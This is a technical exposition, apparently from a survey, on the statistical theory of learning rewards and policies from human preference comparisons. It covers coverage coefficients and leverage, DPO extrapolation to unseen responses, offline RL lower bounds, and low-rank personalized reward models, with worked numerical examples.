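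Some dependence on the density ratio is unavoidable without further structure. Zhan and colleagues prove that for any C above 1, there are problems on which every algorithm loses at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and √((C − 1)/n).

For a linear class, K is at most the leverage of ψ(π) − ψ(b) if the denominator averages over the actual dataset. For any class, K is 0 when the comparator is the baseline, so the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline carries over from the linear case.

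### One dataset under five reward classes

A small example shows the role of the reward class. It has one prompt, five responses, and three features, which record whether a response cites a source, whether it gives an example, and how much longer it is than the plain answer y₁.

| Response | Source | Example | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
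| y₄ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| y₅ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the comparisons are between y₂ and y₁, and half are between y₃ and y₁. The baseline always returns y₁. The next table gives K under the least favourable true reward in each class, for comparators that always return y₂, y₄ or y₅.

| Reward class | y₂ | y₄ | y₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.41 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Constant on clusters | 1.41 | ∞ | 1.41 |
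| Linear in the three features | 1.41 | 2 | ∞ |
| Linear with one nonzero weight | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| Kernel | 1.41 | ∞ | ∞ |

Let s and t be a candidate's errors on the two kinds of compared pair. Its typical error on the data is then √((s² + t²)/2). Its error on y₂ is s, which is at most √2 times the typical error. This holds for all five classes because people compared y₂ directly.

The cluster class assumes that the reward depends only on which additions a response contains, not on its length. y₂ and y₅ are therefore in the same cluster, and evidence about y₂ applies fully to y₅. y₄ stays uncovered because it contains both additions and no compared response does. Under this class, the data must cover every cluster, but not every response. A policy that rewords every answer without moving probability between clusters is perfectly covered, however large its density ratio on individual responses.

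Under the linear class, the features of y₄ are the sum of those of y₂ and y₃, so the error on y₄ is s + t, at most twice the typical error. But the data do not bound the error on y₅, because every addition in the data also made the answer longer. Raising the weights on source and example by 1 and lowering the weight on length by 1 changes none of the reward differences between compared answers, but it raises the reward of y₅ by 1.

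The sparse class contains every reward that depends on only one of the three features. Two such rewards differ in at most two weights, whereas the undetectable change just described involves all three, so the labels can distinguish any two rewards in this class. In the worst case, the true reward has weight 2 on the source and the candidate has weight 1 on length. They disagree by 1 on each kind of compared pair and by 2 on y₅.

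*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) treats the general case, in which at most k of d weights are nonzero. Its upper bound holds even if Σ is not invertible, as long as every block of Σ formed from between k and 2k features is. The squared error on the compared pairs is then proportional to k · log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. For d = 4,096 and k = 20, k · log(d/k) is about 106, roughly 1/38 of d. The estimator that achieves this rate must search through all sets of k features, which is infeasible for large d. A practical alternative penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights and comes close to the same rate under a further condition on Σ.

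A kernel class uses a measure of similarity between responses instead of explicit features. It is equivalent to a class of linear rewards in possibly infinitely many features, with a weight vector of length at most B. In the example, suppose the reward of y₁ is fixed at 0, each other response has a similarity of 1 with itself, y₂ and y₅ have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. Two rewards in this class can agree on y₂ and y₃ and still differ on y₅, so K is infinite. But they can differ on y₅ by at most 2B · √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.87B, compared with 2B without any data. For y₄, which resembles nothing in the data, the limit remains 2B.

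For such classes, the effective dimension replaces d in the error on the data. It is the sum of sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ), where s₁, s₂, … are the eigenvalues of Σ in the kernel's feature space. A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if the data vary along it by much more than λ, and nearly 0 if they vary by much less. With sⱼ = 1/j² and λ = 1/10,000, the effective dimension is about 157, although there are infinitely many features. A low effective dimension makes the reward easy to estimate on the compared pairs but does not make the data cover anything else. In the five-response example, the effective dimension is below 2, but the data still do not cover y₄.

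Shrinking a class never raises K, because the maximum is then taken over fewer candidates. The unrestricted class contains the linear one, which contains the sparse one, so the entries in the table fall in that order. But a smaller class is a stronger assumption, and it may be impossible to test with the labels. Suppose the labels show that y₂ and y₃ are each better than y₁ by 1. Under the sparse class, length must be the cause, so y₅ is no better than y₁. Under the cluster class, y₅ is as good as y₂, so it is better than y₁ by 1. Both classes fit the labels perfectly and have a small K for y₅, but at most one is right.

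### Leverage of the average and average leverage

In the linear case, K is bounded by the leverage of a single vector, the feature difference between comparator and baseline averaged over prompts. Because leverage is a norm, Jensen's inequality implies that this bound is never larger than the average of the leverages computed separately at each prompt.

Opposite differences can cancel across prompts just as they can across responses. In the accuracy-and-formality dataset, Σ = diag(0.5, 0.005). Suppose users send legal questions and requests for jokes equally often, and the comparator is one unit more formal than the baseline on legal questions and one unit less formal on jokes. The average leverage across prompts is 14.1, but the average difference is zero and therefore has zero leverage.

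This cancellation requires formality to have the same weight for both kinds of prompt. If each kind had its own weight, the errors in the two weights would be unrelated, and the worst case would combine them. In an unrestricted class, errors never cancel across prompts because the rewards for different prompts are independent.

Even when errors cancel, the guarantee covers only the average over this mix of prompts. If legal questions rise to 60% of prompts, the average difference becomes 0.2 units of formality, with a leverage of 2.8. A learner can also apply the penalty separately at each prompt, choosing the response with the highest fitted advantage minus f times its leverage. This is simpler than scoring whole policies, but the bound on its loss is 2f times the comparator's average leverage.

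Accurate rewards at individual prompts also require more coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* makes the corresponding distinction for value functions. Covering the average feature vector is enough to estimate a policy's value, but estimating a function accurately across a distribution requires covering every feature direction in which that distribution varies. The relevant coefficient is the largest ratio of uᵀΣ_πu to uᵀΣu over all directions u, where Σ_π is the comparator's counterpart of Σ. In the formality example it is 1/0.005 = 200, the square of 14.1.

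### Values learned one step at a time

So far a response has been a single choice with its own reward. In problems with several steps, an action also affects which situations, or states, come next. A learner then often estimates the value of an action, meaning the total reward that follows it under a given policy. One method, bootstrapping, fits the value at one step to the observed reward plus the learner's estimate of the value at the next step.

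In this setting, even the best feature coverage may not make it practical to evaluate a policy. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that the values of every policy are linear in d known features, and that the feature covariance is I/d at every step, which is the best coverage possible for feature vectors of length at most 1. Under these assumptions, any algorithm still needs a number of samples at least proportional to (d/2)^H to evaluate a policy over H steps.

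The construction has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. From an ordinary state, the first of two actions leads to the next special state, and the second leads to that state's counterpart at the next step. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state. Each ordinary state has a separate feature for each action. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the m first-action features, divided by √m. The data contain every pair of ordinary state and action equally often but never the special state.

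The first action has the same value q in every ordinary state, so linearity forces the special state to have the value m · q/√m = √m · q. At the step before, q is this larger value, and it grows by a factor of √m again. Over H steps, an expected reward of r₀ in the ordinary states at the last step grows to r₀ · m^(H/2), so a value of 1 at the start corresponds to an expected final reward of m^(−H/2). Each observed reward is +1 or −1, so telling this expected reward apart from zero takes on the order of m^H samples, or about 10 billion with 20 features and 10 steps.

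Leverage does not reveal this failure, because the special state has a squared leverage of d, the same as every state and action in the data. In an ordinary regression, independent errors in the m features would partly cancel. Here the first-action estimates all reuse the same estimate from the next step, so their errors are equal and add up. With only one step, there is no later estimate to reuse, and least squares succeeds with a squared error in the weights of order d/n.

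Wang and colleagues describe two conditions that prevent the explosion. Either the next states must stay close to the data in feature space, or the class must satisfy Bellman completeness, which means that adding the reward to the expected next-step value of any function in the class gives another function in the class. Completeness is an awkward assumption because enlarging a class can break it. In the one-step setting, by contrast, enlarging the class never makes it less likely to contain the true reward.

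*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a coverage number that accounts for this growth. It analyzes LSTDQ, a standard algorithm for estimating linear values, without assuming completeness. Let B now be the matrix that best predicts the next step's features from the current ones on the data. We start from the policy's average initial features, apply B repeatedly, and take a discounted average of the results, which gives later steps less weight. The feature-dynamics coverage is the squared leverage of this average, and the main term of the evaluation error is proportional to its square root, divided by √n.

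With a single step, this number reduces to the squared leverage of the policy's average features. The main term then has no factor of √d, because evaluating one policy requires accuracy in only one direction. Under completeness, B predicts average next features exactly, and the number equals the squared leverage of the average features the policy visits. If the values are constant on clusters of states, it becomes a density-ratio measure between clusters. Without completeness, the predicted features can grow without limit even though the actual features are bounded.

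Wang and colleagues' construction is an example of the last case. From a special state, the real next features are those of another special state and have length 1. But B maps each first-action feature to the special state's vector, so it maps that vector to √m times itself. After H − 1 predictions, the squared leverage is d · m^(H−1) = 2m^H, which matches the exponential number of samples.

Learning a reward from comparisons of complete chatbot answers avoids this problem, because the learner can estimate a policy's average reward by sampling answers from the policy. If the outcome also depends on an environment whose behaviour is unknown, the bound of Zhan and colleagues has a second term, with its own coverage coefficient, for the error in estimating that behaviour.

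### One label for a whole sequence

When labels compare whole sequences, the data may contain every action at every step and still give no information about the actions' separate rewards. Zhan and colleagues construct a case with one state and two actions, where only the last two steps matter. Every sequence in the data uses the first action at one of these steps and the second action at the other. One possible reward gives 1 for the first action at each of these steps, and another gives 1 for the second action instead. All sequences in the data then have a total reward of 1 under both, so each label is equally likely to favor either sequence. The best policy earns 2 by repeating the right action, but no number of labels can identify that action. Each action can appear half the time at each step, so the step-by-step density ratio is only 2.

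Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a positive result with step-by-step density ratios. For total rewards over H steps, their algorithm loses about H² · √(C/n), where C is now the largest such ratio for the best policy. The same rate holds for pairwise preferences, up to constants that depend on the comparison model. The results are compatible because Ren and Xie assume that the data come from a policy that chooses actions based only on the current state and step. With one state, such a policy chooses each action independently, so the data also include sequences that repeat an action, and their labels can separate the two rewards. The proof also assumes completeness.

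Ren and Xie prove that the factor H² is unavoidable when each sequence has a numerical label. The number of sequences needed for a given accuracy grows as H⁴, while the known lower bound for data with a reward at every step grows as H³.

Their result depends on a sequence's reward being the sum of its step rewards. If a sequence instead receives 1 when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, any learner needs at least 2^(H−2) labelled sequences to guarantee an expected loss below 1/8, even when the step-by-step density ratio is at most 2. For 30 steps, that is about 268 million sequences. The class-relative coefficient K reflects this difficulty. Suppose each step has two possible actions, the data choose between them at random, and each candidate reward function rewards exactly one sequence. Any two candidates then agree on all but two of the 2^H sequences, but they disagree completely about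 a policy that always produces one of those two. K therefore grows in proportion to 2^(H/2), although the step-by-step ratio stays at 2.

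## How far the structure reaches to unseen responses and prompts

When the reward is linear, the guarantee holds even if neither the comparator's responses nor its prompts appear in the data. A learner can therefore find a response that is better than any of the responses people compared.

### A response better than any in the data

Song and colleagues use their three-response example to prove that direct preference optimization (DPO) can raise the probability of an unseen best response while lowering the probability of every response in the data. In the example, the features are (1, 0) for y₁, (½, ½) for y₂ and (0, 1) for y₃, and people compare only y₁ and y₂.

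The proof requires true weights of (1, 10), which make the rewards 1, 5.5 and 10. Both the preprint and the NeurIPS proceedings version misprint the weights as (10, 1).

The same inference from the compared pair now favours y₃. Since y₂ leads y₁ by 4.5, y₃ must lead y₂ by another 4.5. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.3 for y₂'s lead over y₁ and about 0.6 for y₃'s lead over y₁.

If the reference policy is uniform and the KL penalty has weight β = 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

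| Response | Compared | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | yes | 1 | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| y₂ | yes | 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| y₃ | no | 10 | 0.333 | 0.989 |

Both compared responses lose probability, including the one people nearly always chose. Researchers had often observed this during DPO training and found it puzzling. Song and colleagues argue that it can be desirable, because if the best response is missing from the data, probability has to move away from the responses in it.

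DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF here because of how the policies are parametrized. DPO uses β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward. If π and π₀ both have probabilities proportional to exp(w · φ(y)), each with its own weights w, this reward is linear in φ(y) up to a constant. Training with DPO is then the same logistic regression on feature differences as fitting a linear reward model.

### Spanning features without spanning differences

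Song and colleagues check coverage using the features rather than their differences. They compute the average of φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ over the responses in the data and require the feature vectors of every policy's responses to have bounded length when measured with the inverse of this matrix. The example passes this test because (1, 0) and (½, ½) span the plane.

We now add a fourth response, y₄, with features (1, 1). The weights (1, 10) and (−9, 0) both put y₂ ahead of y₁ by 4.5, so they fit any set of labels equally well. But the first puts y₄ 5.5 above y₂, and the second puts it 4.5 below. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, y₄ gets a probability of 73% under the first and 0.01% under the second.

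Raw-feature coverage is therefore the wrong test for comparison data. It even ranks the two unseen responses in the wrong order. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common in the data, the squared length in Song and colleagues' test is 10 for y₃ and 8 for y₄, so y₄ looks better covered. The feature-difference covariance Σ ranks them correctly. The data vary only along (−½, ½), which is exactly the difference between y₃ and y₂. The difference between y₄ and y₂ is (½, ½), which is perpendicular to that direction and therefore has infinite leverage.

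The original example avoids the problem because the two features add up to 1 for each of y₁, y₂ and y₃. Raising both weights by the same amount therefore adds the same constant to all three rewards, which doesn't affect the policy. The features of y₄ add up to 2, so the same change raises its reward by twice as much and does affect the policy.

With a single prompt whose compared responses form a connected graph, the feature differences span either as many dimensions as the features or one fewer. With many prompts, the gap can be as large as the number of prompts. For example, in a dataset with 1,000 prompts and one pair of responses per prompt, the features can span 2,000 dimensions, but the differences span at most 1,000.

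A learner without evidence about y₄ still assigns it a reward. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights moves them only along the feature differences between compared responses, so it ends with weights (−4.5, 4.5) and gives y₄ the same reward as y₂. This tie comes from the starting point, not from anyone's preferences. Comparisons of y₄ with any of the other responses would determine its reward relative to theirs.

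### Extrapolation by direct preference optimization

Song and colleagues tested extrapolation in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. They drew 99 of the feature vectors at random, scaled so that the absolute values of their entries add up to 1, and set the last vector to (1, 0, …, 0). The first reward weight was 5 and the others were random numbers between −2 and 2, so the last response was the best. They then generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Ordinary RLHF and DPO both raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

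The simulation's conditions favoured correct extrapolation. The reward was exactly linear, the 50 compared responses varied in every direction that separated any of the 100, and there were 625 labels for each weight. If the random vectors came from a normal distribution before scaling, the best response had a leverage of about 9 relative to an average one, and its lead of about 5 had a standard error of only about 0.2. The simulation confirms that DPO can extrapolate correctly when the assumptions hold, but it does not test those assumptions.

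In the simulation with 500 unrelated responses, the unseen responses gained probability without any evidence in their favour. The DPO loss depends only on probability ratios between compared responses, and these ratios stay the same if all compared responses lose the same fraction of their probability to the unseen ones. The loss therefore does not determine the total probability of the unseen responses.

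This total would fall in the simplest setup, where the policy has one adjustable score per response, starts out uniform and follows the plain gradient. Each comparison then raises one score by as much as it lowers another, so the compared scores spread out while their average stays the same. This increases the sum of their exponentials, which leaves a smaller share of the probability for the unseen responses. The rise that Song and colleagues observed must come from some other detail of their setup. In both cases, the outcome depends on the training procedure and not on how good the unseen responses are.

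Language models show both the geometry of the three-response example and its dangers. For a one-token response z, a language model computes the score W_z · h, where h is a vector that represents the prompt and W_z is a vector that belongs to the token. The token vectors thus act as features and h acts as the weights. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, prove that when DPO trains on a single comparison, the log-probability of any other token z changes in proportion to

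W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected),

apart from a term that is the same for all tokens. The corresponding product in Song and colleagues' example is ½ for y₃ and 0 for y₄, which is why y₃ gains. In real models, the favoured token can be a bad one. When Razin and colleagues trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

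They found the same effect with complete responses. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so most comparisons hardly varied in the behavior the training was meant to change. When they kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were most distinct by a measure based on the model's internal representations, the refusal rate rose instead. The probability of both compared responses can therefore fall both when training extrapolates successfully and when it fails harmfully.

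DPO also differs from a linear reward model in how it handles new wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that if the internal representations are fixed and responses are one token long, DPO's implicit reward ranks unseen tokens no better than chance, because each token has its own trainable vector. A linear reward on the same representations uses one weight vector for all responses, so it can rank unseen tokens correctly if the representations are well structured.

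### New combinations, greater distances and new directions

An unseen response can be new in several ways, and estimating its reward depends on the linear assumption differently in each. Suppose the features of an answer are its numbers of worked examples, citations and jokes. The two answers differ by one worked example in half of the comparisons and by one citation in the other half. They never differ in the number of jokes. The table gives the leverage of three unseen answers relative to a plain one, and the standard errors of their reward differences with 20,000 comparisons of answers with similar rewards.

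| Unseen answer | Feature difference | Leverage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example and one citation | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.03 |
| Ten worked examples | (10, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 0.2 |
| One joke | (0, 0, 1) | ∞ | unlimited |

The answer with one worked example and one citation combines two directions that the data cover separately. Its leverage is low, but the estimate assumes that the values of the two additions sum. If a citation adds nothing once there is a worked example, the learner overrates this answer by the full value of a citation. The learner cannot detect this error from the labels if no compared answer contained both.

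Responses that change many features at once also have high leverage. Suppose there are 4,096 features, and each compared pair differs by one unit in a single feature, with all features equally common. Each compared pair has a leverage of 64, while a response that changes 20 features has a leverage of about 286. Even with 300,000 comparisons, the standard error for that response is about 1.

The answer with ten worked examples moves along a covered direction, but ten times as far as any comparison did. This extrapolation has a larger standard error and relies on the tenth example being worth as much as the first. If readers tire of examples, the tenth is probably worth less, and the reward is nonlinear in the number of examples. The learner in Song and colleagues' example also extrapolates along a covered direction, but only to twice the compared distance.

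Linearity does not help with the joke, because no comparison has tested its weight. In real data few features are exactly constant within pairs, so there is no sharp line between a new direction and a barely covered one. If we replaced the number of jokes with a humour score that varied by 0.001 within pairs, the leverage of one unit would be finite but so high that the estimate would be useless in practice.

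Leverage ranks these answers sensibly, but it measures only the error from noisy labels. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce that error but would not show whether the tenth example is worth as much as the first.

### Why optimization seeks out high leverage

High leverage might be rare among randomly chosen responses, but a policy optimizer compares many responses and favours those with the highest fitted reward. Some of these are truly good, and the reward model overrates others. Large overestimates are most common where leverage is high.

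Suppose 1,000 candidate responses have the same true reward, and the standard error of the fitted reward is 0.02 for 990 of them and 0.2 for the other 10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest error averages about 0.065 among the 990 and about 0.31 among the 10. One of the 10 has the highest fitted reward about 99% of the time, although they make up only 1% of the candidates.

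In a linear model, the reward errors on different responses all come from the same error e in the weights, so they are not independent. This makes the search more likely to favor overrated responses. A response that differs from the baseline by u is overrated by e · u, so the optimizer gains most from the error by moving in the direction of e, which usually has its largest component where the data vary least. In the dataset with Σ = diag(0.5, 0.005) for accuracy and formality, the expected squared error of the formality weight is 100 times that of the accuracy weight. If the true reward depends on neither feature and the optimizer can move one unit in any direction, it moves almost entirely along formality.

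Optimization increases leverage even when the weights are exactly right. A linear reward keeps rising in the direction of its weights, so the best response lies at the edge of what the policy can produce. In Song and colleagues' simulation, the best response puts all its weight on a single feature, while a typical random response spreads its weight across 16 features. An optimizer that can produce an answer with 30 worked examples will do so if each one adds to the fitted reward, even if no response in the comparisons had more than two. Good coverage of ordinary responses therefore does not ensure good coverage of the responses that optimization selects.

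### One set of weights for all prompts

The linear reward can generalize to new prompts because all prompts share a single weight vector θ. If two responses to a new prompt have the same feature difference as a pair compared at another prompt, the linear reward gives both pairs the same reward difference. Comparisons of recipes can then provide information about travel advice, provided that features such as accuracy have the same weight in both. If each prompt had its own weights, the reward could still be linear at each prompt, but comparisons at one would provide no information about another.

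Transfer fails if a new prompt requires a direction that the other prompts do not cover. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with N prompts and two responses to each. At all prompts but one, the better response's feature vector minus the worse one's is (1, 0). At the remaining prompt, the difference is (−½, √3/2). The true weights are α · (½, √3/2), so the better response's reward is higher by α/2 at every prompt.

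Suppose the comparisons miss the exceptional prompt and every label favours the better response. The maximum likelihood estimate among weight vectors of length at most α is then (α, 0). This estimate ranks the responses correctly at the other N − 1 prompts, but at the exceptional prompt it scores the better response α/2 below the worse one. The learner is confidently wrong there because the covered part of the feature difference points the wrong way and the estimate gives the uncovered part zero weight. For N = 1,000, α is about 13.8 in this construction, and 50 comparisons at randomly chosen prompts lead to this mistake with probability at least 90%.

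The seriousness of the mistake depends on how performance is measured. Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt, where the loss is about 6.9. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the loss is only about 0.007, so a policy could easily meet a guarantee for average reward while always giving the wrong answer to one kind of request.

One proposed algorithm repeatedly asks people to compare the pair of responses with the highest leverage across all prompts, using a version of Σ that gives more weight to comparisons between closely matched responses. The loss at the worst prompt shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The algorithm needs new labels during training, so it can't improve a dataset that can't be extended. But developers can use the unweighted leverage to choose prompts and pairs before they collect any labels.

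### Preferences that change with the prompt

Transfer across prompts can also fail where the leverage is low. Suppose one unit of brevity adds 1 to the reward of a casual chat answer but subtracts 1 from the reward of a mathematical proof, because shorter proofs usually skip steps. A reward model with a single brevity feature is trained on pairs of chat answers that differ by one unit of brevity, and it learns a weight of 1. Given two proofs that also differ by one unit, it scores the shorter one higher by 1, when the longer one should score higher by 1.

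One unit of brevity has a leverage of only 1 here, so as chat comparisons accumulate, the estimated uncertainty falls and the pessimistic penalty shrinks towards zero, but the error remains. Adding a few comparisons of proofs does not correct it. If 10% of the comparisons involve proofs, people prefer the shorter answer 68% of the time overall, and the fitted weight is 0.78. If half involve proofs, the fitted weight is 0, so brevity has no effect on the learned reward for either task.

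Adding a feature for the type of prompt does not help, because it cancels within each pair. The prompt can influence a preference only through interaction features, which combine a property of the prompt with a property of the response. Here, a suitable interaction feature equals brevity if the prompt asks for a proof and 0 otherwise. The reward is then linear again, with true weights of 1 for brevity and −2 for the interaction.

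The interaction feature needs its own coverage. It is always 0 in chat comparisons, so a one-unit difference in the brevity of a proof, which is now (1, 1), has infinite leverage. The infinite leverage is an improvement because a pessimistic learner no longer favours short proofs without evidence. But the leverage becomes finite only if some comparisons involve proofs. If a fraction q of all comparisons do, the leverage of (1, 1) is exactly 1/√q, or 10 when q is 1%. In that case, only 200 of 20,000 comparisons help to estimate the value of brevity in proofs.

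Each interaction feature corrects the model but reduces how much it transfers between prompts. With 20 response features and separate weights for 50 kinds of prompt, there are 1,000 weights instead of 20, and the bound on the typical error in the data, which grows with √d, becomes about seven times as large. With separate weights for every prompt, nothing transfers. Developers also have to know which distinctions between prompts matter. If brevity is also harmful in legal advice, a feature that applies only to proofs won't correct the model there.

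Such preferences are common enough to test for. *RMGAP* (2026) writes each prompt to ask for the style of one particular response, and reports average scores of about 70% for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and about 63% for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM.

### Training a policy on a sample of prompts

Even if the reward is known, a policy trained on some prompts must still perform well on others. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) isolate this problem in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* by assuming that the learner knows the true reward of every response to each of n training prompts, so their setting has no comparisons or label noise. The true reward is θ* · φ(x, y), and the policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)). Training adjusts θ to maximize the average reward minus the KL divergence over the n prompts.

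The central object is a matrix V, the covariance of the features among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. It covers the same directions as the feature-difference covariance would for pairs of responses drawn independently from the policy, because the expected Σ for such pairs is 2V. The gradient of the training objective is

V · (θ* − θ).

Training therefore stops changing θ once θ* − θ has no component in the directions that V covers. If V covers all directions, θ must equal θ*, and the policy is optimal on every prompt. Li and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability when n is large enough, but the number of prompts their proof requires grows at least as fast as d³ and exceeds 8 trillion for d = 4,096.

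For the realistic case where V leaves some directions uncovered, they assume that the feature vector of any response to any prompt is the sum of a vector in the directions V covers and a residual of length at most εₙ, where εₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Under this feature-coverage assumption, they prove that the loss relative to the best policy is at most proportional to n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. To prove this, they show that replacing one training prompt changes the learned policy's value on any prompt by an amount of order n^(−1/2), which limits how much worse the policy can do on new prompts than on the training prompts.

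Most of the result follows directly from the assumption. Once training has converged exactly, θ* − θ is perpendicular to the covered part of every feature vector, so the reward error on any response is at most the length of θ* − θ times εₙ. The loss under the KL-penalized objective is at most proportional to the square of this error, so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², much faster than the rate in the theorem. The theorem's rate is slower because its proof compares average performance on the training prompts with average performance on all prompts. That difference fluctuates by about n^(−1/2), but it affects the learned policy and the best policy almost equally.

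When training has not converged, the loss also depends on the number of steps T. The bound gains a term of order T^(−1/4) if each step uses all prompts and T^(−1/8) if each step uses one. With n = 10,000 prompts, reducing this term to n^(−1/2) = 0.01 takes 10⁸ steps in the first case and 10¹⁶ in the second.

The constant in Li and colleagues' bound contains the inverse of V's smallest positive eigenvalue. If V covers k directions and feature vectors have length at most 1, that inverse is at least k. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as √(k/n), although they describe the result as independent of the dimension.

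The 1/n rate of the residual is assumed rather than derived, and the assumption is demanding because it must hold for every response to every prompt. Suppose one feature direction matters only for a topic that makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing this topic, and the residual for prompts on the topic is then as long as the whole feature vector.

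A condition on the average prompt would be much easier to justify. If each prompt involves one of k directions, the probability that a new prompt involves a direction missing from the n training prompts is at most k/(e · n), however unevenly the directions are distributed. With 1,000 directions and 10,000 training prompts, that is at most 3.7%. So a shrinking residual is plausible for most prompts, but not for the rarest ones.

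The only evidence for the theorem comes from simulations. Li and colleagues placed all feature vectors in a space of 24 or 32 dimensions, gave each prompt two responses, trained on 7 to 22 prompts and tested on 15,000. The loss fell roughly in line with n^(−1/2), but over this range n^(−1/2) falls only from 0.38 to 0.21, so many other rates would fit about as well. Each prompt's pair of responses adds at most one direction, so even the largest training set left at least two directions uncovered, and the experiment did not reach the point where the residual becomes negligible. The simulations also assumed a linear reward. Li and colleagues warn that developers could underestimate alignment errors if they apply the bounds where human preferences are not linear.

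## Low-rank rewards and features learned from the data

The guarantees so far concern a single reward, and most of them assume that the features are known. But people want different things from an answer, so a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons can only be a compromise. Fitting a separate reward for each person would avoid this but leave very little data for each fit. With a low-rank reward, all users share a few features, which the learner estimates from the data, and differ only in how much weight they give to each.

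If φ(x, y) is the vector of d raw features, the reward of user i is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · Aφ(x, y),

where A is a k × d matrix common to all users and wᵢ contains the user's own k weights. The k entries of Aφ are the shared features. In terms of the raw features, user i has the weight vector θᵢ = Aᵀwᵢ, and the weight vectors of all users lie in the same k-dimensional subspace.

### The number of unknowns

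With 1,000 users and 4,096 raw features, learning a separate linear reward for each user requires 4.1 million weights. A low-rank reward with k = 8 requires 40,768 parameters, of which 32,768 are entries in A and 8,000 are user weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counts parameters this way for its method, which learns A on top of a frozen reward model with 4,096 outputs.

Of these numbers, 64 are redundant, which leaves 40,704 unknowns, or about 41 per user instead of 4,096. The redundancy exists because, as Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, mixing the shared features with any invertible k × k matrix changes no reward if the user weights change to compensate. The data can therefore determine the subspace but not the individual features, so a row of A has no meaning on its own.

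### Pooling users and fitting a new one

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyze a two-stage learning method. The first stage pools the comparisons of N users and finds the matrix A and the user weights that together make the labels most probable. The second stage keeps A fixed and fits only the k weights of a new user, by ordinary logistic regression on differences in the shared features. The method then uses pessimism to select a policy, as before.

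Suppose that every user, including the new one, labels n pairs. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the reward range, the new user's loss relative to a comparator is at most

K · √(k²(d + N)/(N·n) + k/n),

where K is the coverage coefficient for that user. The first term under the root comes from the error in the shared features and the second from the error in the new user's weights. In the example with 1,000 users, the two terms are 326/n and 8/n, compared with 4,096/n for a separate linear reward. Sharing therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed per user by a factor of about 12, much less than the factor of 100 in the number of unknowns.

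Adding users lowers the first term, but never below k²/n (64/n here), because each user adds k unknown weights. Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to K · √(k/n) that holds regardless of how many other users there are. Even when N is very large, the upper bound is about √k times the lower bound, and they leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

### What the data must cover at each stage

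If A is exactly right, a new user's comparisons only have to vary along the k shared features. Eight suitable pairs can span eight directions, but an accurate fit needs more pairs because the labels are noisy. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses active learning to choose questions for a new user, so that a few answers are informative about all the weights.

The pooling stage also needs variation among users. Park and colleagues assume that the N users' weight vectors are spread over all k directions, so that the sum of their squared components in any direction is at least a constant times N/k. Suppose that k = 2 and that all 1,000 users give accuracy a weight of 1, but only 10 give humour a weight of 1 and the rest give it 0. The sum in the least represented direction is then about 10, while N/k is 500. Only 1% of the users provide evidence about humour,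 and the data from the other 99% do not make up for this.

The number of raters also limits how well a model works for the wider population of users. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, bound the gap between a model's average loss on the data and its average loss over all users. With a fixed number of raters, the bound approaches a positive constant as each rater labels more pairs. As the number of raters grows, the bound shrinks to zero in proportion to one over the square root of that number, even if each rater labels only one pair. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is smallest with one label per rater.

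That advice is better suited to evaluating a given model than to discovering shared features. Suppose half of the users give humour a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of −1. With one label per user, people choose the funnier response half the time, so humour seems irrelevant. With two labels per user on pairs that differ by one unit of humour, a user's two choices agree 61% of the time instead of 50%, which shows that humour matters. Learning how people differ therefore requires several comparisons from the same person.

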